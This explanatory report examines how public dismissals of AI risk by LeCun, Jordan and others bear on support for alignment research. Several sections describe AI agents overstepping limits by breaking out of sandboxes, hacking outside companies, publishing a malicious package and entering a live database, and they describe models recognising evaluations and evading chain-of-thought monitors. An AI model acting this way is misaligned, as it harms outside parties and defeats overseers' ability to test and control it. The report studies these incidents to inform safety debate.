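# How public figures' framings of AI risk affect support for alignment research

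## Public figures, AI risk and alignment research

Alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are very capable or unsupervised. People who do or fund this work often say their reason is AI risk, which is the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI, especially from systems that escape human control. Public figures disagree about that risk. Some of the scientists who developed today's AI methods, and the heads of several companies that sell AI systems, have warned that it extends to human extinction. Other scientists, executives and politicians have said that the danger is unreal, remote or easily handled. This report calls such public statements dismissals. Their effect on support for alignment research is a separate question from whether they are correct, since even a correct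 dismissal could reduce funding for useful work.

In Paris on 13 June 2023, Yann LeCun called the idea that AI poses a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called computing's Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He granted that machines would one day outsmart people, but said this was many years away and that they would still run in a data centre "with an off switch". He then put his position unusually plainly: "And if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." He compared the worriers to someone asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers did later make turbojets very reliable. He also opposed regulation meant to stall AI development, a day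 before European Union lawmakers approved their version of rules for the technology.

The remark contains the stopping claim, which is that developers will not build, or will stop building, any system they find to be unsafe. Whether that is true depends on how companies behave and how easy unsafe systems are to recognise. The remark is not obviously hostile to alignment research, because someone has to find out whether a system is safe, and that is part of what alignment researchers do. But a listener could also conclude that the problem is already being handled and that the money would do more good elsewhere.

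### What the research is, and who pays for it

Developers don't write a modern AI model's behaviour line by line, but train it on a large amount of text and other data. They then train it further by rewarding the answers and actions that human raters, or models used in their place, score highly. The resulting model does the kind of thing that earned high scores. This is usually close to what the developers wanted, but sometimes it is only close to what looked good to the raters, and the difference may not show until the model encounters a situation its training never covered. Alignment researchers look for better training signals, study the computations inside models, and design tests to elicit misbehaviour before a model reaches customers. The hardest part is probably supervising a model whose knowledge exceeds its supervisors', because they can't check its work just by reading it.

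Containment is related to alignment, but it limits what an AI system can do, while alignment concerns what the system tries to do. One form of containment is a sandbox, a closed software environment that keeps a program away from the outside world. Building a good one is a computer security problem. Public debate often conflates containment with alignment, and much of what sceptics said in autumn 2026 was about sandboxes.

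AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind carry out and fund much of the alignment research. University groups, non-profit organisations and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also contribute. Outside the companies, a large share of the money has come from philanthropy, especially from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members consider AI one of the gravest dangers. Governments also provide funding. Bengio's non-profit LawZero, which he founded in 2025 to build advanced AI that people can trust, has received CAN$300 million from Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

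Support for alignment research can mean money for it, people entering it, rules that require it, or public approval of it. A statement may affect one of these without affecting another. A famous professor who calls the problem imaginary might put off a doctoral student without changing any foundation's budget. A legislature could require companies to test their models without funding any research. A frightening statement could win public approval while driving people away from the field. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, cites a *Financial Times* report that some staff at the AI Security Institute and at three leading AI companies had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress because they feared their work could cause serious harm. This doesn't show how many people left the field or avoided it, but it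 is reason to doubt that alarm always increases support and dismissal always reduces it.

### What dismissals claim

Dismissals differ in what they deny, and so in what they leave for alignment researchers to do.

The most dismissive public figures say the danger isn't real. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at "0%" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He told CBS News that predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years are irresponsible and have no basis in science (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*). Anyone who believes this has no reason to fund research into preventing catastrophe, though a company with customers would still benefit from ordinary reliability.

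In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, given while he was at Meta, LeCun argued that being intelligent does not make something want to take over. He said that the desire to dominate belongs to social species with hierarchies and that evolution gave it to humans, while orangutans are intelligent but lack it. His argument answers the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine would want power for its own sake, but not the worry, which Hinton shares, that a machine might seek power as a means to some mundane goal its users had set.

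Other public figures dismiss the danger as too far off to matter. In June 2023, for example, LeCun used a comparison with turbojets to argue that human-level AI did not yet exist and that nobody can make a machine safe before inventing it. This argument implies that alignment research is premature rather than pointless, so people who accept it should reconsider the research as AI systems get closer to human level.

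LeCun argues that ordinary engineering will make AI safe. He told TIME that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people in it without testing it first. Airliners became safe through decades of careful work, and he expects the same of AI. He called AI safety "a complicated engineering problem that we haven't even begun to solve", because nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system yet. He proposed hard-wiring a set of objectives so that the system, by construction, cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. Choosing the guardrails, he said, would be somewhat like writing laws for people, and less difficult than others claim. TIME's editors added a note that the trial and error behind aviation safety had involved thousands of passenger deaths, and his opponents would raise much the same objection.

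It is hard to say why this should count as a dismissal of alignment research at all. Building a system that cannot act against its objectives, and choosing those objectives well, is an alignment research programme, and someone who thinks the field has not begun to solve the problem might be expected to want more of it. What LeCun dismisses is the fear, along with the competence of the people who have it. (Those who say AI is unsafe are "naive", he told TIME.)

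The stopping claim differs from the others because it depends on how developers behave, not on any fact about the technology. LeCun's own attitude to stopping is also complicated. In June 2026, Alcolea (2026), in *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*, quoted him in Spanish as comparing people to medieval obscurantists if they block an AI because they believe it is dangerous. This is consistent with "you just don't build it" if he would stop for a demonstrated danger but not for a suspected one. On that reading, stopping would depend on who demonstrates the danger and how early.

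Finally, some critics say that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI already causes. In March 2023, some 1,100 technologists and researchers signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI systems. On 31 March, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written a well-known critique of large language models, objected in a joint statement that the letter drew attention to imagined future minds and away from present wrongs such as the exploitation of workers and the taking of data. They wanted more regulation of AI companies, so dismissing catastrophic risk as they did could plausibly reduce funding for alignment research while increasing demand for regulation.

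People often confuse the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present problems with the complaint that such talk is itself harmful. In May 2026, LeCun called extinction fears "extremely destructive" and said that a small proportion of high-school students were depressed because of them (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). He wanted the warnings to stop and was not asking people to attend to a neglected present problem with AI.

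Public figures combine different framings of AI risk. In a few sentences in Paris, LeCun said that the fear of AI was a projection, that the technology was many years away, that engineers would make it safe, and that developers would stop if it couldn't be made safe. If his audience became less supportive of alignment research, it would be hard to tell which claim had caused the change.

### LeCun and Jordan in autumn 2026

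By the autumn of 2026, people debating AI risk could point to real events. In July, OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a widely read post that employees of the leading AI companies "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

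LeCun, who had left Meta and founded a company called AMI Labs, told Forlini in an interview published on 1 October that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents and thought them "totally preventable". He blamed the sandboxes, which he called "leaky and horribly designed", and said that many AI labs do not understand cybersecurity. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He meant this as reassurance that the agents had not rebelled. An alignment researcher could agree with him and find this less reassuring, because a system that pursues its assigned task by means its developers never wanted is a standard example of the alignment problem. Forlini also notes that an OpenAI safety researcher made the same complaint about cybersecurity that week and gave it as one of the main reasons why AI may do "great harm to the world".

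The rest of the interview was about people. LeCun said those who work in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", meaning effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work and that he called "super toxic". He called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "completely deluded". He also said that when Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI claim AI could kill everyone, they frighten the public and give their own industry the worst marketing campaign imaginable. These remarks don't address whether alignment is hard, but they could considerably affect whether students want to join the field or ministers want to meet its members.

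LeCun spoke in Seoul on 12 October, and reporters there gave rather different accounts of what he said. According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he called an AI takeover science fiction. He said that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity, and that no all-powerful AI will suddenly appear because progress comes gradually in many fields. 박 also reports him saying that developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards, and that developers can fine-tune large language models (train them further on chosen examples) so that they don't give dangerous answers.

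金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial portal, gives a more qualified version of LeCun's view. He concedes that users can "jailbreak" language models by using particular prompts to get around their restrictions, and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain a model's behaviour completely. He hopes instead for systems that check safety constraints before they act, which he thinks engineers can build, though not easily. The two accounts are compatible, since users may still find prompts that get around a model's training to refuse. But a reader of 박's report would think the problem largely solved, while a reader of the Chinese one would know that the present method falls short and that LeCun thinks so. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, quotes another part of his argument, that nobody can ensure a system will act safely unless it can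 predict the consequences of its own actions. AMI Labs is developing technology meant to make such predictions, so LeCun has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, much as the heads of language-model companies have interests in theirs.

Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer and Berkeley professor emeritus who now works at the French institute Inria, took a similar view when he spoke to the newspaper *Libération*. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he says superintelligence is not an absurd idea but calls it "a science-fiction term". He doesn't mind people discussing it in private, but he thinks making it the dominant public subject is very harmful to technological development and to young people. Jordan describes Hinton's route to superintelligence as copying brains in silicon and pooling what the copies learn, and he finds none of these steps credible.

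Jordan was, if anything, harsher on OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack than many of those who warn of extinction. He blamed the hack mainly on "bad engineering practices". He said chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how badly things could go wrong, whereas OpenAI had run rather stupid experiments that let its agents do as they liked and encouraged them. He described the companies' calls to slow down as "theater", a way to look responsible before selling shares to the public while keeping control of how governments regulate them. But when Cerf asked about Hinton and Bengio together, Jordan distinguished between them, saying that Bengio "takes action and does things that directly focus on safety". He thus made a point of crediting a leading voice in the extinction debate for doing safety research, even though he regards the whole debate as science fiction.

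### The warnings on the other side

Hinton addressed a briefing for United States senators on 16 September 2026. That month, he warned that even with no bad actor involved, an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). A subgoal is a step towards another goal. An AI given almost any large task will do better at it with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off, so it could seek power without valuing power for its own sake.

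Bengio told the news agency AFP in the same week that humanity is "losing control" of AI, and asked for guardrails like those on nuclear arms. But in January he had told Goldman (2026) that his new research had improved his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". He fears the outcome and thinks research can change it, and most of the case for funding alignment research depends on both beliefs.

AI company heads have been voicing alarm for longer than their critics sometimes acknowledge. Early in 2023 Altman described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us". Later that year executives and scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with nuclear war. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed it, and when Fortune (2026) asked her how likely extinction was, she answered, "It's not zero." Heads of other kinds of business were split. Of 119 chief executives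 surveyed at a Yale meeting in June 2023, 42% thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, while 58% said it never would and they were not worried.

In September 2026 Amodei called for slower improvement of AI models. Altman and Elon Musk agreed at once, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it the right direction, according to 김 and 김 (2026) in *AI 수장들도 "개발 늦춰야"*. McKinney and Haggard (2026), in *Why AI needs more time*, describe the leaders as asking the American government to regulate them and slow development. A month later two of the so-called godfathers of AI signed a letter proposing an international body to set containment measures, according to Landymore (2026) in *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*. LeCun and Jordan also found OpenAI's containment inadequate, though the two camps agree less on what the sandbox failures mean than on what went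 wrong.

### Framing, elite cues and charitable readings

The usual account of framing comes from the political scientist Robert Entman's 1993 article "Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm". To frame an issue is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, and so promote a definition of the problem, a view of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. For example, LeCun treats the Hugging Face hack as a break-in caused by bad sandboxes, holds the company responsible and sees better engineering as the remedy. Bengio treats the same kind of event as a sign of lost control, to be remedied through treaties and institutions. These framings can lead audiences to want different responses even if neither man says anything false about the hack.

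An elite cue is a signal from a trusted leader or expert that people use in place of studying an issue themselves. In the classic work on the subject, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that people take in messages from politicians, journalists and experts roughly in proportion to how closely they follow public affairs, and reject those they recognise as clashing with their existing loyalties. When a pollster asks for their opinion, they answer from whatever considerations come to mind. So when elites agree, attentive citizens move towards the agreed view, and when elites divide along party lines, attentive citizens on each side move apart. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award disagree about AI risk but don't belong to rival parties, so they give little guidance to a citizen who wants to defer to experts. A party leader gives a far clearer signal, which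 is why President Trump's "hoax" remarks are relevant here.

A single sentence from LeCun can influence people both by framing AI risk as an engineering problem and by coming from a Turing Award winner. To tell the two effects apart, a researcher would have to vary the words and the speaker separately.

A charitable reading takes a statement in the most reasonable sense that is consistent with what the speaker said. Read this way, LeCun's "you just don't build it" means that AI should be built only if it is safe, so somebody must test whether it is. But LeCun also spoke against regulation meant to stall AI, so reading him charitably doesn't justify calling him an advocate of a legal duty to halt. A charitable reading also doesn't make someone an ally, meaning a person whose words or acts add to support for alignment research, whatever their view of extinction risk. A sceptic such as Gary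 Marcus or Andrew Ng might deserve a charitable reading of what they meant without being an ally, because being an ally depends on the effects of what they say or do.

### The kinds of evidence

Readers can assess by argument whether the stopping claim is sound and whether the comparison with jets is a good one, but not what listeners did after hearing them. Recorded exchanges between sceptics and alignment researchers come closer to showing that, because they include any points a sceptic conceded or research they backed. However, there are few such records, and people tend to preserve the memorable conversations.

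Surveys of AI researchers show how many of them take the risk seriously and how highly they rank work on it. They seldom show why, and a researcher who doubts the risk may have reached that view long before LeCun commented on it. Survey experiments are better at identifying causes because experimenters randomly assign respondents to read different messages, so differences between the groups' answers can only come from the messages or from chance. But these experiments usually measure opinions minutes after respondents read one short text, and nobody's budget or career depends on the answers.

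Opinion polls taken before and after a real statement involve a real speaker and audience, but other events between the polls can also affect the results. Between early September and mid-October 2026, Americans could have heard about Coxon's resignation, the executives' call for a slowdown, Hinton's briefing, Huang's "0%" and LeCun's interview, any of which could have contributed to a change in the polls over those weeks. Policy records show what governments required and funded, which is the support that counts most in practice. However, officials heard the warnings and the dismissals at the same time, and they rarely write down which changed their minds.

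## Does "just don't build it" understate the difficulty of alignment?

LeCun's remark in Paris is hard to fault as advice, but as a reason not to worry about AI risk, it depends on four assumptions: developers can tell in time that a system is unsafe, they will stop if they can tell, nobody else will build the system instead, and a safer design is available, so that stopping doesn't mean giving up advanced AI indefinitely.

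If everybody recognised the danger of AI and stopped building it, the world would be safe without a better design. But people would have to give up the benefits they had hoped for, and every year somebody would have more reason to start again. A safer design would provide enough of those benefits for people to keep avoiding the dangerous ones.

LeCun's remark understates the difficulty of alignment, and corporate greed is only part of the reason. The events of 2026 offer more support than one might expect for the assumption that developers will stop when a system is unsafe, since a leading company halted valuable work more than once. They offer much less support for the assumption that developers will detect the danger. The assumption that nobody else will build an unsafe system fails unless developers or governments coordinate, and whether a safer design is available is still an open research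 question.

### Telling in time that a system is unsafe

The best argument for early detection depends on AI progressing gradually, a point LeCun stressed again in Seoul. If each generation of AI is only somewhat more capable than the last, its first failures should be small, and engineers can study them before anything worse happens. Aviation worked roughly like this. After two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in flight in early 1954, investigators put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked. The cause was metal fatigue, and manufacturers designed later jets to withstand it.

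AI developers can point to a similar case. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would attack unauthorized targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, did so 48% of the time. The newer GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Engineers found a fault, measured it and apparently removed it within months, which is about what LeCun would have predicted.

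A score of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. If a developer runs 300 trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials), and a popular agent may carry out millions of tasks. OpenAI also wrote this test after the failure had reached another company's computers.

How much a passed test should reassure anyone also depends on how common unsafe systems are. Suppose, for illustration, that one system in ten is unsafe, and that tests catch 80% of the unsafe systems while wrongly flagging 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are unsafe and 20 of those pass. Of the 900 safe systems, 810 pass. In total, 830 systems pass and 20 of them are unsafe, so a system that has passed has a 2.4% chance of being unsafe. That is far more risk than airline passengers would accept,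 but it is about three quarters lower than the original 10%.

Suppose that unsafe systems behave better during testing, so the tests catch only 30% of them. The probability that a system is unsafe after passing then rises to 8.0%, not much better than the 10% the developer would face without any tests.

| Out of 1,000 systems | Tests catch 80% of unsafe systems | Tests catch 30% of unsafe systems |
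|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, fail the tests | 80 | 30 |
| Unsafe, pass the tests | 20 | 70 |
| Safe, fail the tests | 90 | 90 |
| Safe, pass the tests | 810 | 810 |
| Unsafe share of those that pass | 2.4% | 8.0% |
| Safe share of those that fail | 53% | 75% |

Tests could lose their value in this way if models can tell them from real use, and there is now considerable evidence that they often can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with its November models. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. The two generations scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz, but not OpenAI, takes this as a sign that developers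 are losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

GPT-6 Astra had already been hard to test. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples when the model was reasoning at high effort. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that overseers could less easily detect misbehaviour from the evidence they could see. But Forkast adds that monitors watching only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol.

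None of this establishes a drop like the one from 80% to 30%. A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have anyway. It can also misjudge what the testers want. OpenAI's alignment researchers describe how a model might correctly work out that it is in an alignment evaluation but wrongly conclude that it will be rewarded for following dangerous instructions, which would make it look worse than it is. The same researchers found that after a lot of reinforcement learning (training by reward), a model's reasoning about its own situation could become so elaborate that they struggled to tell whether it believed it was being evaluated. This is arguably worse for the stopping claim than a bias of known size, which a developer could correct for.

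Developers also have to find the problem soon enough to act on it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. Limited use by OpenAI's staff revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access. Anthropic's pre-release audits also did not reveal misalignment as severe as its models later showed when they broke into outside systems. One break-in happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while assembling transcripts for outside investigators. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic alerted them, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

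Developers learned that something was wrong with all these models after building them, so LeCun's "don't build it" is awkwardly worded. Developers can learn something from smaller versions of a planned system, but most of their tests need a working model. An untested airliner in a hangar harms nobody, whereas in 2026 AI models did harm while companies were testing them. The sensible version of the remark is probably "don't release it", but that rule would not have prevented the break-ins.

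Developers can sometimes tell in time that a system would be dangerous, but it isn't safe to assume they will. Gradual progress has so far given them warnings that did fairly little harm, but only after the systems were built.

### Leaky sandboxes and misaligned models

LeCun would probably object that the models in these incidents weren't unsafe. He blamed the sandboxes and poor human oversight (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). If he is right, there was no misalignment to detect, and the companies only need better security engineers.

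Anthropic first explained its own incidents similarly. All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model tries to hack a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. When Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures and said its models appeared to have mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), judging instead that the models had interpreted evidence in biased ways that justified carrying on, and had recklessly pursued the task even when this could cause harm.

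The case that worried Anthropic most involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. It found credentials that let it reach the real internet, then planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to open an account and thought it needed a phone number to get the address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. Eventually it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms scanning for malicious packages. One machine leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a firm's live database. Throughout, the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

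If that was an honest mistake, LeCun's explanation is nearly sufficient. Anthropic's researchers ran several experiments to test whether it was. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three places, about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence as real, but rarely did so during the task.

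The researchers also rewound the transcript to just before the model committed to its plan, added evidence that the internet was real, and let the model continue from there many times. The share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. The model gave up its original route every time only when they inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

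Some findings support LeCun. The model mostly stopped once the facts were beyond doubt. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. None of the instructions specified which systems were off limits. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it because it shared the fictional company's name. That model attacked much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. So LeCun is about half right that the agents did what people asked of them, since no instruction lists everything its author would object to.

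Anthropic's assessment also calls for caution. The company was judging its own products, it used other models to grade many of the outputs, and an edited transcript is not the same as the original event. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents with wide access to transcripts and staff.

Anthropic itself believes that the break-ins would not have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated, so it doesn't dispute LeCun's point about sandboxes. Both faults were necessary. In a sound sandbox the same choices would have harmed nobody, and a better-aligned model would have left strangers' systems alone even with the door open. The trouble with treating the two as separate problems is that misalignment can weaken the security. When Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, they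 missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated persuaded the monitor as well. (Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did catch it.)

### Whether developers stop

OpenAI announced the first of its two main pauses on 18 August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company gave two triggers, the Hugging Face hack and preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might cross the threshold for "Critical" hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs.

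OpenAI put stronger barriers between its research computers and the internet, and it extended automated monitoring to training runs that had gone without it. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. If a monitor raises a serious alarm and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the work. The monitors rely partly on models' chains of thought, which research by Anthropic and others has found don't always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew this and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their chains of thought.

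About a month later, on 20 September, one of OpenAI's agents got out again. It was in a training run, working on a search task with an offline copy of the web, when it found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It conceded that its safety case, its argument for why the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). An automated alert went out within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later, 北京商报 reports. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that a kill switch failed.

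The September escape counts somewhat against LeCun's account of the summer's incidents. OpenAI had been doing roughly what he recommends since July. It had designed its new network controls so that a single compromise would not give a model unauthorised access to the internet, but an agent still got through. The company also said that the training run's rewards already penalised this kind of escape, and that it would begin a new run with more alignment measures instead of restarting that one. Better engineering did help in one respect, because people learned of this escape within minutes rather than months.

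Work resumed on 1 October. OpenAI explained in November in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually try to break the containment. A central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Most of these measures limit what a misaligned model could do and for how long. They are good reasons to resume if the worry was a hole in the sandbox, but weaker ones if the worry was that the model had looked for a hole.

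OpenAI paused training at real expense and abandoned a training run, which shows that commercial pressure does not make stopping impossible. But one pause lasted about two weeks and the other eleven days, other research continued, and OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough. It went on to release Astra. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the September announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the decision came from public pressure and how much from the technical finding. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again.

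The harder case is one where the evidence is ambiguous and the fix might take years. In the table above, 53% of the systems that fail the good tests are in fact safe, as are 75% of those that fail the poor tests. A manager who sees a warning would often be right to suspect a false alarm, and would have strong commercial reasons to suspect one even more often. Aviation is not a comforting precedent. Boeing's 737 MAX kept flying for more than four months after the first of its two fatal crashes, until regulators grounded it after the second.

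Anthropic said it didn't need a pause like the one in August because its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About three weeks later, the company published its assessment of Mythos 5, although those exercises had run without the safeguards that protect its released models. 北京商报 reports that by late September Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training.

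The premise that developers will stop therefore holds for short pauses after an obvious incident. It remains untested for a long, costly halt based on disputed evidence.

### Whether somebody else builds it

Even if every developer were honest and careful, one of them could still make a mistake. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed cases in which any one of several people can act on behalf of everyone, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether the action would do more good than harm. Whether the action happens then depends on the most optimistic estimate, so it happens too often, and mistakes become more likely as more people are able to act. In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates a dangerous virus, and most of them want to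 keep the discovery secret, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

If ten developers each consider building the same dangerous system, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%. So the chance that at least one of them builds it is about 40%. With twenty developers, it would be 64%. Even 5% is optimistic, because the better of the two sets of tests in the earlier example misses 20% of unsafe systems. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten independent developers makes this mistake is 89%.

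Real developers' mistakes aren't independent, because developers use similar methods, read each other's research and employ some of the same outside testers. If their errors coincided perfectly, the chance that anyone went ahead would fall back to 5%, though if one did, all ten would. The real chance is presumably somewhere between 5% and the figure for independent errors. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest several remedies, including sharing evidence before anyone acts and deferring to the group's judgement. For AI developers, that would mean telling competitors about worrying test results and agreeing beforehand to take a competitor's warning seriously.

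The best case for this premise is that few organisations can afford to build the most advanced models, and their leaders have started to talk about slowing development. Axios reports that the leading companies signed a joint letter on "pacing" AI development. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated slowdown that outsiders could verify. In September, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers. LeCun could say that these early steps toward coordination show the system working.

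Axios noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Condon reports that Trump, shortly after his meeting with Xi, told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China and meant to stay ahead. This competition makes the problem worse than in the philosophers' model, where everyone wants what is best for all. A developer who expects a rival to go ahead anyway may decide it is better to be first, despite doubts about safety.

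Published models are a further difficulty for "you just don't build it", which assumes that the developer can still decide what happens to a model. In his interview with TIME, LeCun defended Meta's decision to give its AI models away, arguing that the benefits to society were so large that people might want to live with the risks. He may well have been right about the models of 2023. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, other people can run and modify it whatever the developer later learns.

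This premise does not hold in general. It could become true only through agreements, shared testing or law, and getting those takes much more than each developer's good sense.

### LeCun's safer design

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a 2022 paper by LeCun, sets out the main parts of the design he has in mind, which he has since called "objective-driven AI". A language model produces its answer one piece at a time, and the limits on its behavior come from training. LeCun's system would instead make plans and check each one against fixed objectives before acting.

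Roughly, the system's perception module would estimate the current state of the world, and its actor module would propose a sequence of actions. The world model, learned from observation, would predict the resulting states. A cost module would score each one, with higher scores being worse. The actor would then adjust the sequence to lower the total score, carry out the first step or two, check the result, and plan again.

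In symbols, let s be a state of the world, a an action, and W the world model, so that W(s, a) is the predicted next state. The system looks for the actions that minimise

C_task(s₁) + C_guard(s₁) + C_task(s₂) + C_guard(s₂) + …

over the states that W predicts. The task cost C_task measures how far the system is from doing what its user asked. The guardrail cost C_guard is high for states that the designers want it to avoid, whatever the user asked for. In the 2022 paper, the cost module also has two parts of another kind: an intrinsic cost, which the designers fix and the system can't change, and a critic, which the system trains to predict what the intrinsic cost will be further ahead than it can plan in detail.

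This design should make the system harder to jailbreak, because the user's words would affect only the task cost and the guardrails would still apply to every plan. If the designers treated the guardrails as absolute limits rather than costs to trade off, the system would reject any plan that it predicted would break one. This is presumably why LeCun expects the guardrails to hold by construction.

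However, the guarantee covers only predicted states, as scored by the cost module. If the world model fails to predict that an action will injure someone, the guardrail won't prevent it. The designers also have to turn "don't injure anyone" into a function that a computer can calculate from the system's internal description of a scene. Suppose they use the number of people showing signs of distress to the cameras. A plan in which nobody is distressed would have a low cost, but so would a plan in which people are distressed where no camera can see them. A powerful planner searches through many plans for ones with low costs, so it is rather likely to find plans that score well but violate the designers' intentions.

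Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, made a detailed argument about this in 2023 in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He accepted that LeCun's architecture might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone first solved the hard technical problem of what to put in the intrinsic cost, a part of the system that works something like innate drives in humans. LeCun's paper doesn't specify the intrinsic cost in enough detail to show that the resulting AI would care about people, and Byrnes argued that the drives it does suggest would more likely produce an AI that didn't. Hinton's worry about subgoals applies to such a system too, since power could help it lower its costs.

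LeCun's comparison of guardrails with laws is partly fair, since legislators don't need to foresee every case. But they can rely on judges to interpret unclear laws, on police to enforce them, and on most citizens not wanting to hurt their neighbours. They can also amend a law after someone finds a loophole. A planner that minimises a written cost is more like a skilled tax lawyer looking for loopholes, and an amendment may come too late to prevent harm.

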